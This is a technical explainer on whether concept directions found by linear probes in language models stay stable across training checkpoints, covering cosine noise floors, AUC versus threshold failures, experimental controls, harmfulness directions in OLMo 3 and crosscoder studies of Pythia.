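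Cosines also need consistent units. To compare two probes, Tsatsos converts each to its raw weights, w/σ. Raw coordinates work badly for mean-difference directions, however, because a few residual stream coordinates have enormous values and dominate the cosine. In one of Tsatsos's models, the raw cosine between the base and distilled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending only on which group of prompts was left out. For mean-difference directions, Tsatsos therefore divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before computing the cosine.

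### Why can a low cosine appear without movement?

Fitted probes are estimates, so a low cosine between two of them may reflect the fitting rather than the model. One reason is that many weight vectors can classify the same examples equally well. If two coordinates carry the same signal, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) classify equally well, although their cosine is 0.

When activations have many dimensions, many different vectors w can give the same scores. Tsatsos uses 450 prompts, and activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates. At least 3,646 independent directions are therefore at right angles to all of the prompts' activations, and adding any of them to w would leave all 450 scores unchanged. The penalty on large weights removes these components, which leaves w as a weighted sum of the training activations. A new sample of prompts therefore gives a different w, even at the same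 checkpoint. Changing the penalty can also change the direction of w. A very strong penalty pushes logistic regression towards the mean-difference direction in standardised coordinates.

The fitting method also affects which direction is found. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a model's failures on medical questions into three kinds. Probe weights had cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 with contrastive vectors, but the two methods were right 51.2% and 51.5% of the time. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), three standard methods gave three different directions for predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. That comparison is less well controlled because the methods' best accuracies also differed, ranging from 0.81 to 0.97.

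Weights also differ from mean-difference directions because they are chosen to separate the classes, which can involve cancelling noise, while the mean difference only describes where the classes lie relative to each other. In the stretching example, the mean difference points along (1, 0), but the probe x − y has weights (1, −1). The two vectors are 45° apart, although they describe the same concept at the same checkpoint.

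Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations undoes the cancellation. Within each class in this example, x has variance 10, y has variance 9 and their covariance is 9. The product is (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0), which is the mean-difference direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas did the same with their real probes. The resulting vector had a median cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference in both models, but only 0.30 with the original weights in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

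In theory, the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be nearly perpendicular, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves. They have to align closely only if both have lengths near 1.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also measured how much a probe varies when the model stays the same. They fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar fits. The median cosine between those two was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weight vectors (about 35° and 33°), and 0.99 in both models for the mean-difference directions (about 8°). Any two fits shared three-quarters of their training questions, so fits to entirely separate questions would probably be less similar. But these figures come from the least similar of the ten pairs, so a typical pair is more similar.

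A cosine of 0.8 between probes from two checkpoints could therefore occur even if the concept's direction did not change. Between Tsatsos's base and distilled models, for example, the probe weights had cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, while the mean-difference directions had cosines of 0.82 to 0.86. Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes for the same model differ, so he treats the weight cosines as lower bounds on agreement rather than as measurements of rotation.

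The OLMo figures in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* are easier to interpret. The directions from the post-trained versions were nearly identical, so the method gives almost the same vector when the model barely changes. The lower cosine between the base model and the post-trained versions therefore probably reflects some real movement after the base stage, not just fitting noise. Refitting on new samples of prompts would show how much of the drop comes from that movement.

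Mean-difference directions are better for measuring angles, since they vary less from fit to fit. But they can stay the same while a frozen probe fails, as in the stretching example, so they can't replace the transfer matrix.

### Why does a high cosine need a noise floor?

Mean-difference directions are estimates too, so their sampling noise determines what cosine to expect between two estimates when the underlying direction hasn't changed. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a formula for this expected cosine, called the noise floor. The paper studies quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but the formula applies equally to checkpoints.

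Suppose each class has n examples, each with d coordinates. Within a class, every coordinate has the same standard deviation σ, which is a single number, unlike the vector of standard deviations above. The true class means are a distance δ apart, and ρ = δ/σ is that distance in standard deviations. We split the examples into two halves and compute a mean-difference direction from each.

Each half has n/2 examples per class, so each coordinate of a class mean has variance σ²/(n/2) = 2σ²/n. Subtracting one class mean from the other adds their variances, which gives 4σ²/n. Each estimate is therefore the true difference plus noise with that variance in each of the d coordinates.

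The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average it contributes nothing to their dot product, which is δ². It does make each vector longer. The average squared length is δ² + 4dσ²/n. A cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths, so

expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

κ combines all the quantities that determine the floor. More examples or a wider separation between the classes raises the floor, and more coordinates lower it.

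In one row of Varshney's simulations, n = 512, d = 4,096 and ρ = 10, so κ = 512 × 100 / 4,096 = 12.5. The expected cosine is 1/(1 + 0.32) = 0.758, and the simulated average was the same. Two estimates of one unchanged direction would therefore be about 41° apart. A row with four times as many examples and half the separation has the same κ and the same floor.

The formula contains a 4 because it compares halves, each with only n/2 examples per class. With two independent samples of n examples per class, the noise variance would be half as large, so the 4 would become a 2 and the expected cosine in this example would rise to 0.86.

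The noise floor is the cosine expected if a direction has not moved, whereas random vectors show the cosine expected if two directions are unrelated. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.758 is almost 50 standard deviations above zero, which is overwhelming evidence that the two directions are related. It is also exactly what an unmoved direction would give. Comparing a cosine of 0.5 only with random vectors would make a direction that has rotated by 60° look stable.

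Varshney also measured ρ in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. ρ ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers, which gives floors of 0.978 to 0.994. The formula assumes each class forms a round cloud. Real activations don't, but the formula's predictions were within 0.0008 of the values measured by splitting the prompts. The prompts came from two very different datasets, so a subtler concept may have a much lower floor.

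With floors this high, even a cosine of 0.996 is ambiguous. Chhabra and Khalili reported that value for the direction behind refusals in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after quantization, but did not give the number of prompts. Varshney estimated the floor by carrying ρ over from the smaller model in two ways. With 100 prompts per class, the floor would be between 0.958 and 0.984, so 0.996 would be no evidence that the direction had moved. With 1,024, the floor would be between 0.9958 and 0.9984, so 0.996 could reflect a small but real rotation.

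Varshney used a floor to test whether the refusal direction rotated in 4-bit and 8-bit copies of the Qwen model. With 89 prompts per class, the direction in the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Two hundred random splits of the prompts within the 4-bit model gave an average cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The rule was to report a rotation if the cosine with the original fell more than two standard deviations below that average, and 0.965 did. In the 8-bit copy the cosine was 0.9999, well above the corresponding floor of 0.983. A cosine can exceed the floor because both models saw the same prompts and so share much of the sampling noise, while the two halves of a split do not. The rule can therefore miss small rotations, and Varshney recommends reporting "no detected movement" rather than preservation.

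Measuring the floor inside the changed model matters because that model may give noisier estimates. This problem is likely to be worse across training, since early checkpoints may separate the classes poorly. Suppose ρ is 10 at an early checkpoint and 30 at a late one, with n = 512 and d = 4,096 as before. The floors are then 0.758 and 0.966. If we estimate the early direction from one half of the prompts and the late direction from the other half, the expected cosine for a direction that has not moved is the square root of the product of the floors, or 0.86. Dividing an observed cosine by 0.86 corrects for the noise, so an observed 0.60 becomes about 0.70.

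Tsatsos applied a split-half correction to the distilled models and found that it changed the cosines by no more than 0.03. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the rotations of 30° to 35° in those models.

### Why isn't AUC enough?

If the matrix contains only AUCs, it won't show a shift in the scores, the kind of fault that causes many of the threshold failures in released models. Varshney simulated two changes to the activations fed to a frozen probe, using 1,200 examples with 64 coordinates each. The first moved all the activations along the probe's direction, and the second shrank only the signal along that direction.

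| Change | AUC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy at a reset threshold | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | – |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 91% |
| Signal at 0.6 of its strength | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 17% |
| Signal at 0.3 of its strength | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 37% |

The shift left the AUC unchanged but reduced accuracy almost to chance. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. The remaining 9% comes from re-estimating the threshold, since resetting it gives the same accuracy of 0.719 when nothing has changed. Weakening the signal lowered the AUC, and resetting the threshold then recovered only 17% or 37% of the lost accuracy, because the old weights were now wrong relative to the other coordinates and no threshold can correct that.

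A refitted probe regained nearly all the lost accuracy in every case, so under both faults the concept stays decodable but the old probe fails to transfer. To tell the faults apart, Varshney recommends fitting a straight line that predicts each example's new score from its old one. A pure shift gives a slope of 1, while the weakened signals gave slopes of 0.69 and 0.45. The simulation shows that these measures can distinguish the faults, but it doesn't measure how often either occurs in training.

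The experimenter should store the individual scores and fill a second matrix with error rates at the frozen threshold. This adds almost no work because the activations and probes are already available.

### Which controls does the experiment need?

The series should start with an untrained model. Even with random weights, a model's activations contain information about which words are in the prompt, and a linear probe may use it. Maruyama and Pace got high AUCs for harmfulness even at initialisation, so high values on the diagonal do not by themselves show that the model has learned the concept.

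A classifier trained only on the prompt text tests the same concern without using a language model. Tsatsos counted short sequences of characters in each prompt and fitted a logistic regression to the counts. On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, this classifier had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. On OR-Bench, another set of prompts, it reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the weakest probe was only slightly better than character counts. If a probe mainly detects vocabulary, its successful transfer to later checkpoints may show only that the model still encodes words in the same way.

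Other checks change the words directly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* describes three: testing on words absent from the training set, testing on paraphrases, and swapping words between the classes.

Training a probe on shuffled labels tests for a different problem. If the probe still scores above chance on the test set, information has leaked from training to test, or the evaluation has some other flaw. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498 with shuffled labels. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify one of 30 personas in a dialogue. The AUC was 0.73 to 0.97 with the real labels and 0.500 with shuffled ones.

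A full shuffle can be too easy a test, because it also destroys patterns that a probe might exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled labels only among activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because early activations led to the right answer more often than later ones and they wanted to preserve that pattern. In Llama, the control probes scored 0.55, so position alone gave a small advantage, but the real probes scored 0.84. When applied to other tasks, the control probes scored 0.52 and the real ones 0.66. The same procedure would work for the off-diagonal entries of a checkpoint matrix.

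Both the scores and the cosines need repeated fits at each checkpoint. A transfer gap of 0.02 means little if two fresh probes at the same checkpoint differ by that much. Shire and Kim fitted five probes for each comparison and made 1,000 redraws of the harmless prompts used to set and test the threshold. Repeats that share data understate the uncertainty. Tsatsos notes this problem in results from eight rounds of testing, where any two rounds shared six of their seven training groups.

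Checking that the model has changed at all is also important. Tsatsos tried four checkpoints trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations on the same prompts, and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos dropped these checkpoints from the main study because a probe that still works on a nearly unchanged model has not been shown to transfer.

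Comparing a concept's direction with directions for unrelated concepts tests whether its movement is specific to that concept. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from the same prompts. Thirty-five were based on the 35 ways to divide the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", had a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the harmfulness direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions in three model families and slightly less in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family. The rotation of 30° to 35° was therefore typical of directions in these models and is not evidence that distillation changed how they represent harm in particular.

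## Do concept directions stay the same during pretraining?

Concept directions seem to keep rotating throughout pretraining, but after roughly the first thousand steps, a direction from an earlier checkpoint can often still rank examples well. The evidence is thin, because only one of the studies below applies a frozen linear direction to checkpoints from across a pretraining run, and it covers one broad concept in one model. The others measure related properties, such as the angles between different concepts' directions, the transfer of nonlinear probes, or features that have a separate vector at each checkpoint.

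### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

Maruyama and Pace tracked the concept of harmfulness across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random initial weights to the finished assistant. They took harmful prompts from seven harm categories in the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

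For each category at each checkpoint, they computed a mean-difference direction at layer 15 from 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They also computed a general-harm direction from a balanced mix of the seven categories. They used these directions as probes and tested them on about 150 other harmful prompts per category.

The checkpoints are very unevenly spaced:

| Stage | Number of checkpoints | Spacing |
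|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, steps 0 to 9,000 | 10 | 1,000 steps |
| Pretraining, steps 10,000 to 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 steps |
| Pretraining, steps 100,000 to 900,000 | 9 | 100,000 steps |
| Midtraining, steps 1,000 to 40,000 | 5 | about 10,000 steps |
| Extension to longer inputs, steps 1,000 and 10,000 | 2 | 9,000 steps |
| Released base model, SFT, DPO and final assistant | 4 | – |

Neighbouring checkpoints can be 1,000 steps apart or 100,000, so a bigger difference between neighbours late in training doesn't mean the model was changing faster. There is also a large gap after step 900,000. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* uses a checkpoint from step 1,400,000, so pretraining continued for at least that long.

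The fresh directions had an AUC of about 0.9 even at step 0, before any training, probably because the harmful and harmless prompts use different words. To check this, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary while keeping their meaning. At early checkpoints, the AUC for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, though violence and privacy stayed near the maximum from step 0.

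A stricter test used prompt sets from other researchers, who had replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. The untrained model scored near chance on these sets, and AUC rose more steadily with training.

### How far did the harm directions turn?

Maruyama and Pace computed the cosine between the general-harm directions for every pair of checkpoints. The further apart two checkpoints were in training, the lower the cosine. It fell gradually within three blocks of checkpoints and steeply between them. The first block covers early and middle pretraining, the second runs from late pretraining to the base model, and the third contains the SFT, DPO and final versions. The largest single drop came between the base model and SFT, and most of that change persisted in the later versions.

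Maruyama and Pace argue that uneven checkpoint spacing doesn't fully explain these blocks. A long gap between two checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden, but the block boundaries fall inside groups of evenly spaced checkpoints. This argument doesn't cover the drop at SFT, because they don't know how many training steps separate the base model from the SFT version. They also give no noise floor for the cosines, but noise would lower the cosines within blocks too, so it can't easily explain the steep drop between them.

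All seven categories followed nearly the same pattern. The mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts also moved most at the same checkpoints. The lengths of the harm directions changed mainly early in training and then settled, so the later changes were mostly in angle. Maruyama and Pace conclude that training was moving the whole activation space, not harmfulness in particular. Similarly, Tsatsos found that distillation rotated the direction for prompt length more than the one for harm.

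Part of the agreement between categories comes from the experiment's design, though. All seven harm directions are computed by subtracting a mean over Alpaca prompts, so if training shifts that mean, all seven change together. Directions for unrelated concepts, each with its own comparison prompts, would test the conclusion better.

### Does a frozen harm direction keep working?

To test direction identity more directly, Maruyama and Pace took the general-harm direction from one checkpoint and measured its AUC at all the others. They repeated this with directions from several stages of training. The results appear as curves, without a table of values, but the pattern is clear:

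- **Step 0:** The direction did poorly on early checkpoints but gradually reached a high AUC on later ones.
- **Steps 1,000 and 10,000:** These directions worked well throughout pretraining but got worse in the post-trained models.
- **About step 80,000 onwards:** These directions worked well on both later pretraining checkpoints and post-trained models.
- **Post-trained models:** These directions worked on earlier checkpoints back to about step 80,000.

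Step 80,000 is less than 6% of the way through pretraining. A direction found then or later could apparently rank prompts at any later checkpoint, even though its cosine with the newer directions kept falling. Directions from late pretraining also still worked on the assistant, despite the sharp turn between the base model and SFT. As in the Gaussian cloud examples, a direction can turn considerably and still rank well.

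An important weakness of the test is that it uses the original prompts, on which differences in vocabulary are enough for a high score. A frozen direction may therefore transfer because the model still represents certain words similarly, even if its representation of harm has changed. Maruyama and Pace give this explanation for the step-0 direction, which cannot reflect a learned concept of harm. A transfer test on the prompts with matched sentence structure would be more informative.

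Another of their controls suggests that high scores are easier to get by accident late in training. They shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the training prompts, computed a direction from the shuffled groups, and tested it with the correct labels. Over 20 repeats, the mean AUC was 0.512, close to chance. But at later checkpoints, some individual AUCs were very high or very low.

This can happen because a random division rarely splits the harmful prompts exactly evenly. If one group gets slightly more of them, the difference between the group means points slightly towards harm. Once harmful and harmless prompts are far apart compared with the spread within each class, even a small imbalance can determine most of the direction. The AUC is then close to 1 or close to 0, depending on which group got the extra harmful prompts.

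An arbitrary old direction could also score well on a late checkpoint by chance, which may have helped the direction from step 0. But chance would produce low scores as often as high ones, so it doesn't explain well why directions from step 80,000 onwards consistently succeed.

### Can early directions steer the finished model?

Maruyama and Pace also tested whether directions from different stages affect the behaviour of the final assistant. They added directions from six checkpoints to its residual stream, and subtracted them, at strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2. A language model classified each answer as a refusal, a normal reply or incoherent. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Adding a harm direction should make the assistant treat more requests as harmful and so refuse more often.

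Directions from the post-trained models had the strongest effect, and could greatly increase refusals even at low strengths. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had smaller but predictable effects. Those from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the assistant incoherent. Scaling these early directions relative to the assistant's activations still did not give reliable control over refusals, so their length was not the only problem.

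Adding a direction could push refusals close to 100%, but subtracting one reduced them only modestly below the normal rate. Maruyama and Pace suggest that harmfulness is one of several causes of refusal, and they treat refusals only as a rough measure of whether the harm direction works.

With only six checkpoints, the test can't show exactly when steering starts to work. But the results agree with those of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, whose persona vectors also generally steered the assistant more strongly when they came from later in pretraining.

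### Do stable angles between concepts mean stable directions?

Another way to study directions during training is to measure the angles between the directions of different concepts at each checkpoint. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this for six concepts from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concept, a linear probe was trained to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones with similar length, structure and topic.

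The study covers 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson calculated the cosine between each pair of the six weight vectors, then averaged over the 15 pairs and over layers 6 to 15.

| Step | Mean cosine between concepts | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
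| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

The mean cosine rose quickly, peaked around step 5,000 and then declined slowly. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement of the concepts settles before probe accuracy does. The gap is short, though, because accuracy was 0.87 at step 2,000, when the cosine was already near its peak, and had reached 0.97 by step 5,000.

These cosines are also sensitive to how the probes are fitted. In an earlier run without a fixed random seed, the average jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. Fixing the seed removed the jumps. Each probe has 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples, so the random starting values can affect the fitted vector. To check the fits, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs and refitted the probes on the trained model. In layers 6 to 15, the new vectors had an average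 cosine of more than 0.8 with the originals, with one marginal exception. The lower layers were less stable, so the averages leave them out.

Measuring the angles between concept directions, even perfectly, can't show that any one direction stayed in place, because rotating the whole activation space can move the directions without changing the angles between them.

For example, suppose the care direction is (1, 0) and the authority direction is (0.26, 0.97), which is 75° away. Their cosine is 0.26, about the average for the moral concepts in the trained model. Rotating everything by 90° turns care into (0, 1) and authority into (−0.97, 0.26). The two directions are still 75° apart, but the old care direction is perpendicular to the new one. The old authority direction is only 15° from the new care direction, so a frozen authority probe would mostly detect care.

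If the angle between two concept directions changes, at least one of them must have moved. The rise in cosine during the first 5,000 steps is therefore evidence of movement, though some of the rise may come from noisy probes at the start, when there was little to detect. The later stability could mean either that the six directions stayed where they were or that they turned together.

In OLMo 3, the harm directions turned while keeping similar angles to one another. Maruyama and Pace also measured the cosine between each harm category's direction and the general-harm direction at every checkpoint. These cosines changed sharply in the first few thousand steps, then stayed fairly flat for the rest of pretraining. Over the same period, the cosine between the general-harm direction and its own earlier versions kept falling, which the angles within each checkpoint would not show.

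The shared Alpaca prompts probably make the harm categories look more alike than they are. Reblitz-Richardson measured how large this effect can be, using six unrelated concepts such as sentiment, tense and topic. The mean cosine was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences and 0.53 when six such concepts shared one set. The moral probes avoid this problem because each has its own matched sentences.

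### Frozen probes that predict task success

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* has the most complete numbers on transfer between pretraining checkpoints, but for a different kind of probe, one that uses a model's activations on a question to predict how often the model will answer it correctly. A question counts as a success if at least four of eight sampled answers are right. The questions come from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming.

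The paper compares three kinds of probe:

- **Submodel:** A small transformer that reads activations from all layers of the language model. At each layer, a learned matrix converts the model's activations into a form that the probe can add to its own.
- **LoRA:** A set of small changes to the language model's own weights, which make it output a predicted success rate instead of text.
- **Linear:** A separate linear regression at each layer, whose predictions are averaged.

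Only the linear probe uses weighted sums of activations, and it has a different weight vector at each layer. Its AUC was 0.581 on the OLMo 3 checkpoint from step 800,000, compared with 0.789 for the submodel probe. The researchers tested only the other two probes for transfer, so the results below don't show whether any single weight vector works across checkpoints.

For OLMo 3 7B, this table compares fresh probes with probes frozen at step 200,000.

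| Tested at step | Submodel, fresh | Submodel, frozen | LoRA, fresh | LoRA, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.749 | 0.735 | 0.673 | 0.632 |
| 600,000 | 0.777 | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.646 |
| 800,000 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.676 | 0.613 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.643 | 0.596 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.767 | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.573 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.741 | 0.674 | 0.583 |

The submodel probe's transfer gap never exceeded 0.03, even after 1.2 million further steps. The LoRA probe's gap reached 0.10, which left the probe not far above chance. Its changes were learned for the weights at step 200,000, so they probably fit less well as those weights change.

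The matrix for Apertus-8B has submodel probes from seven checkpoints, with steps in thousands. Fresh probes are on the diagonal.

| Probe from | 400 | 800 | 1,194 | 1,670 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,627 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.781 | 0.716 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.743 |
| 800 | – | 0.727 | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| 1,194 | – | – | 0.744 | 0.741 | 0.754 | 0.746 | 0.750 |
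| 1,670 | – | – | – | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.754 | 0.761 |
| 2,000 | – | – | – | – | 0.771 | 0.756 | 0.766 |
| 2,400 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| 2,627 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.786 |

The oldest probe's score fell from 0.781 to 0.716 by step 800,000, but a fresh probe scored only 0.727 there, so the transfer gap was about 0.01. At the final checkpoint, the oldest probe scored 0.743 and a fresh one scored 0.786, so the gap was 0.043.

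The older probes' predicted success rates transferred less well than their rankings of questions. At the final Apertus checkpoint, the mean squared error was 0.109 for the fresh probe, 0.138 for the probe from step 400,000 and 0.160 for the probe from step 1,194,000. The probe from step 1,194,000 ranked questions slightly better than the one from step 400,000 but had a larger error, probably because the overall level of its predictions shifted, which AUC can't detect.

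For OLMo 3 32B, the researchers tested six frozen probes at step 656,000. The probe from step 100,000 had an AUC of 0.747, only slightly below the 0.757 of the probe from step 600,000. There was no fresh probe at step 656,000, so the transfer gap is unknown.

The submodel results are some evidence against a wholesale rotation of activations after step 200,000 in OLMo 3. The whole probe is frozen, including the matrices that read the activations, so a large random rotation would scramble its input. However, the probe reads many directions in many layers and could succeed by relying on the few that move least.

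The probe may also predict success mainly from how hard a question is, which probably changes little between checkpoints. One experiment suggests this. The researchers added random noise to the weights of the OLMo 3 model from step 800,000. With the stronger noise, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe missed most of the drop, but its AUC was still 0.76, so it still tended to give higher predictions for questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. The paper calls the link between activations and success an "invariant property" of the architecture, which goes well beyond what these tests support.

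### How do crosscoders track a feature across checkpoints?

The studies so far start with a concept that the researchers chose and labelled. Sparse autoencoders learn features from the activations without labels, but features learned separately at two checkpoints aren't automatically matched to each other. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint may also fail on another, as McCann found for Pythia-70M. A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together.

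For a token x, let h_t(x) be its activation at checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f(x), and then uses that list to rebuild each activation:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ E_t h_t(x) + b)

ĥ_t(x) = D_t f(x) + b_t

E_t and D_t are matrices for checkpoint t, b and b_t are offsets, and σ is a function that sets most feature strengths to zero. A feature has the same strength on a given token at every checkpoint, but its column in D_t, which is the vector it adds to the activation at checkpoint t, differs between checkpoints.

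Training minimizes the difference between the rebuilt and real activations, plus a penalty that grows with the feature's strength and the length of its vector. If a feature doesn't help rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its vector there towards zero. The vector's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint, and the angle between its vectors at two checkpoints shows how much its direction has changed.

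These vectors resemble mean-difference directions more than probe weights, because they describe what a feature adds to an activation rather than how best to detect it. The crosscoder needs activations from all the checkpoints to calculate a feature's strength, so it isn't a frozen probe. It can show that a feature's vector has changed direction, but not how much accuracy a probe from an earlier checkpoint would lose.

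### When do features form, and how much do they turn?

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints of each model, including all 20 released checkpoints from before step 10,000. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random initial weights, dropped and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later times. Once formed, most features persisted at more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is not the same as 60% of training because many checkpoints come from early in training.

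In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5, and the more complex ones tended to peak later (correlation 0.31).

The directions changed most around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, a feature's vectors from before and after that point were nearly perpendicular on average. After step 1,000 the vectors turned more gradually, and at the end of training they were still clearly similar to the first versions after that step.

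The near-perpendicular angles need some caution because they are averages over features that mostly began to form around step 1,000. Before then, many of these features barely existed, and a vector close to zero has no well-defined direction. Noise could make it perpendicular to almost any other vector in a high-dimensional space, so some of the apparent rotation may be the features first appearing. The later, gradual turning is easier to interpret because the features were present throughout.

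This timing fits the OLMo 3 results well. The harm direction from step 0 did poorly on early checkpoints, while the one from step 1,000 worked throughout pretraining. The two models process different amounts of text per step, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, both studies suggest that concept directions change greatly very early in training and then more slowly, often leaving old directions usable.

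Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied which features matter for subject–verb agreement at different stages of pretraining. An example of this task is choosing "is" rather than "are" after a singular subject. They trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual model BLOOM 1B. They then estimated how much switching off each feature would weaken a model's preference for the correct verb, and compared this effect across checkpoints.

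Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the turning point that Ge and colleagues found at step 1,000 falls at about 2 billion tokens, within this period of rapid improvement.

The features the model used for the task kept changing after accuracy levelled off. For four features in Pythia, the table gives the share of the total effect that occurred at each of three checkpoints.

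| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often detected particular words or parts of words, while later ones detected broader grammatical categories. Many of the most important features were shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of the two. Describing the features involves some judgement, and Bayazit and colleagues warn that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret.

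A similar change happened across languages in BLOOM. After 6 billion tokens, the model had features specific to one language, such as one that detected main verbs only in English. Later in training, more of the important features were shared between languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

An old probe can therefore fail without any rotation, because the feature it relied on has faded and others have replaced it. Fresh probes for plural subjects could score equally well at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens while relying on partly different features. The comparison of effects measures how much each feature matters, not its vector's direction, so it can't show how often features are replaced relative to how often they rotate.

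## What does a high fresh-probe score at every checkpoint prove?

High fresh-probe scores at every checkpoint, which form the diagonal of the transfer matrix, don't prove that the model has had the concept throughout training. A probe may be picking up a feature that merely correlates with the label, and that feature can change between checkpoints while the scores stay high.

Researchers have tracked such scores since at least 2018, when *What you can cram into a single vector* followed probe accuracy over the epochs of an encoder's training. In *Probing Across Time* (2021), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested about 62 checkpoints of the language model RoBERTa and found that it learned grammar quickly and facts more slowly. They refitted their probes at every checkpoint and did not test a probe from one checkpoint on a later checkpoint.

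### Why can a probe succeed on an untrained model?

A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Before training, these vectors are random. Suppose a dataset uses 1,000 different tokens and each embedding has 4,096 coordinates. The 1,000 random vectors are then linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. So for any list of scores s₁, …, s₁₀₀₀, there is a weight vector w with w·eᵢ = sᵢ for every token i. A linear probe can therefore give each token any score, even before the model has learned anything.

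If the experimenter averages the embeddings over a prompt of n tokens, the probe computes

w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n

which is the average of the word scores. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, works the same way.

Random layers blur this information but don't erase it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the embedding remains part of the sum. Untrained attention also tends to weight earlier tokens roughly equally, so even the last position carries traces of the whole prompt. This probably explains why Maruyama and Pace got high scores from an untrained model.

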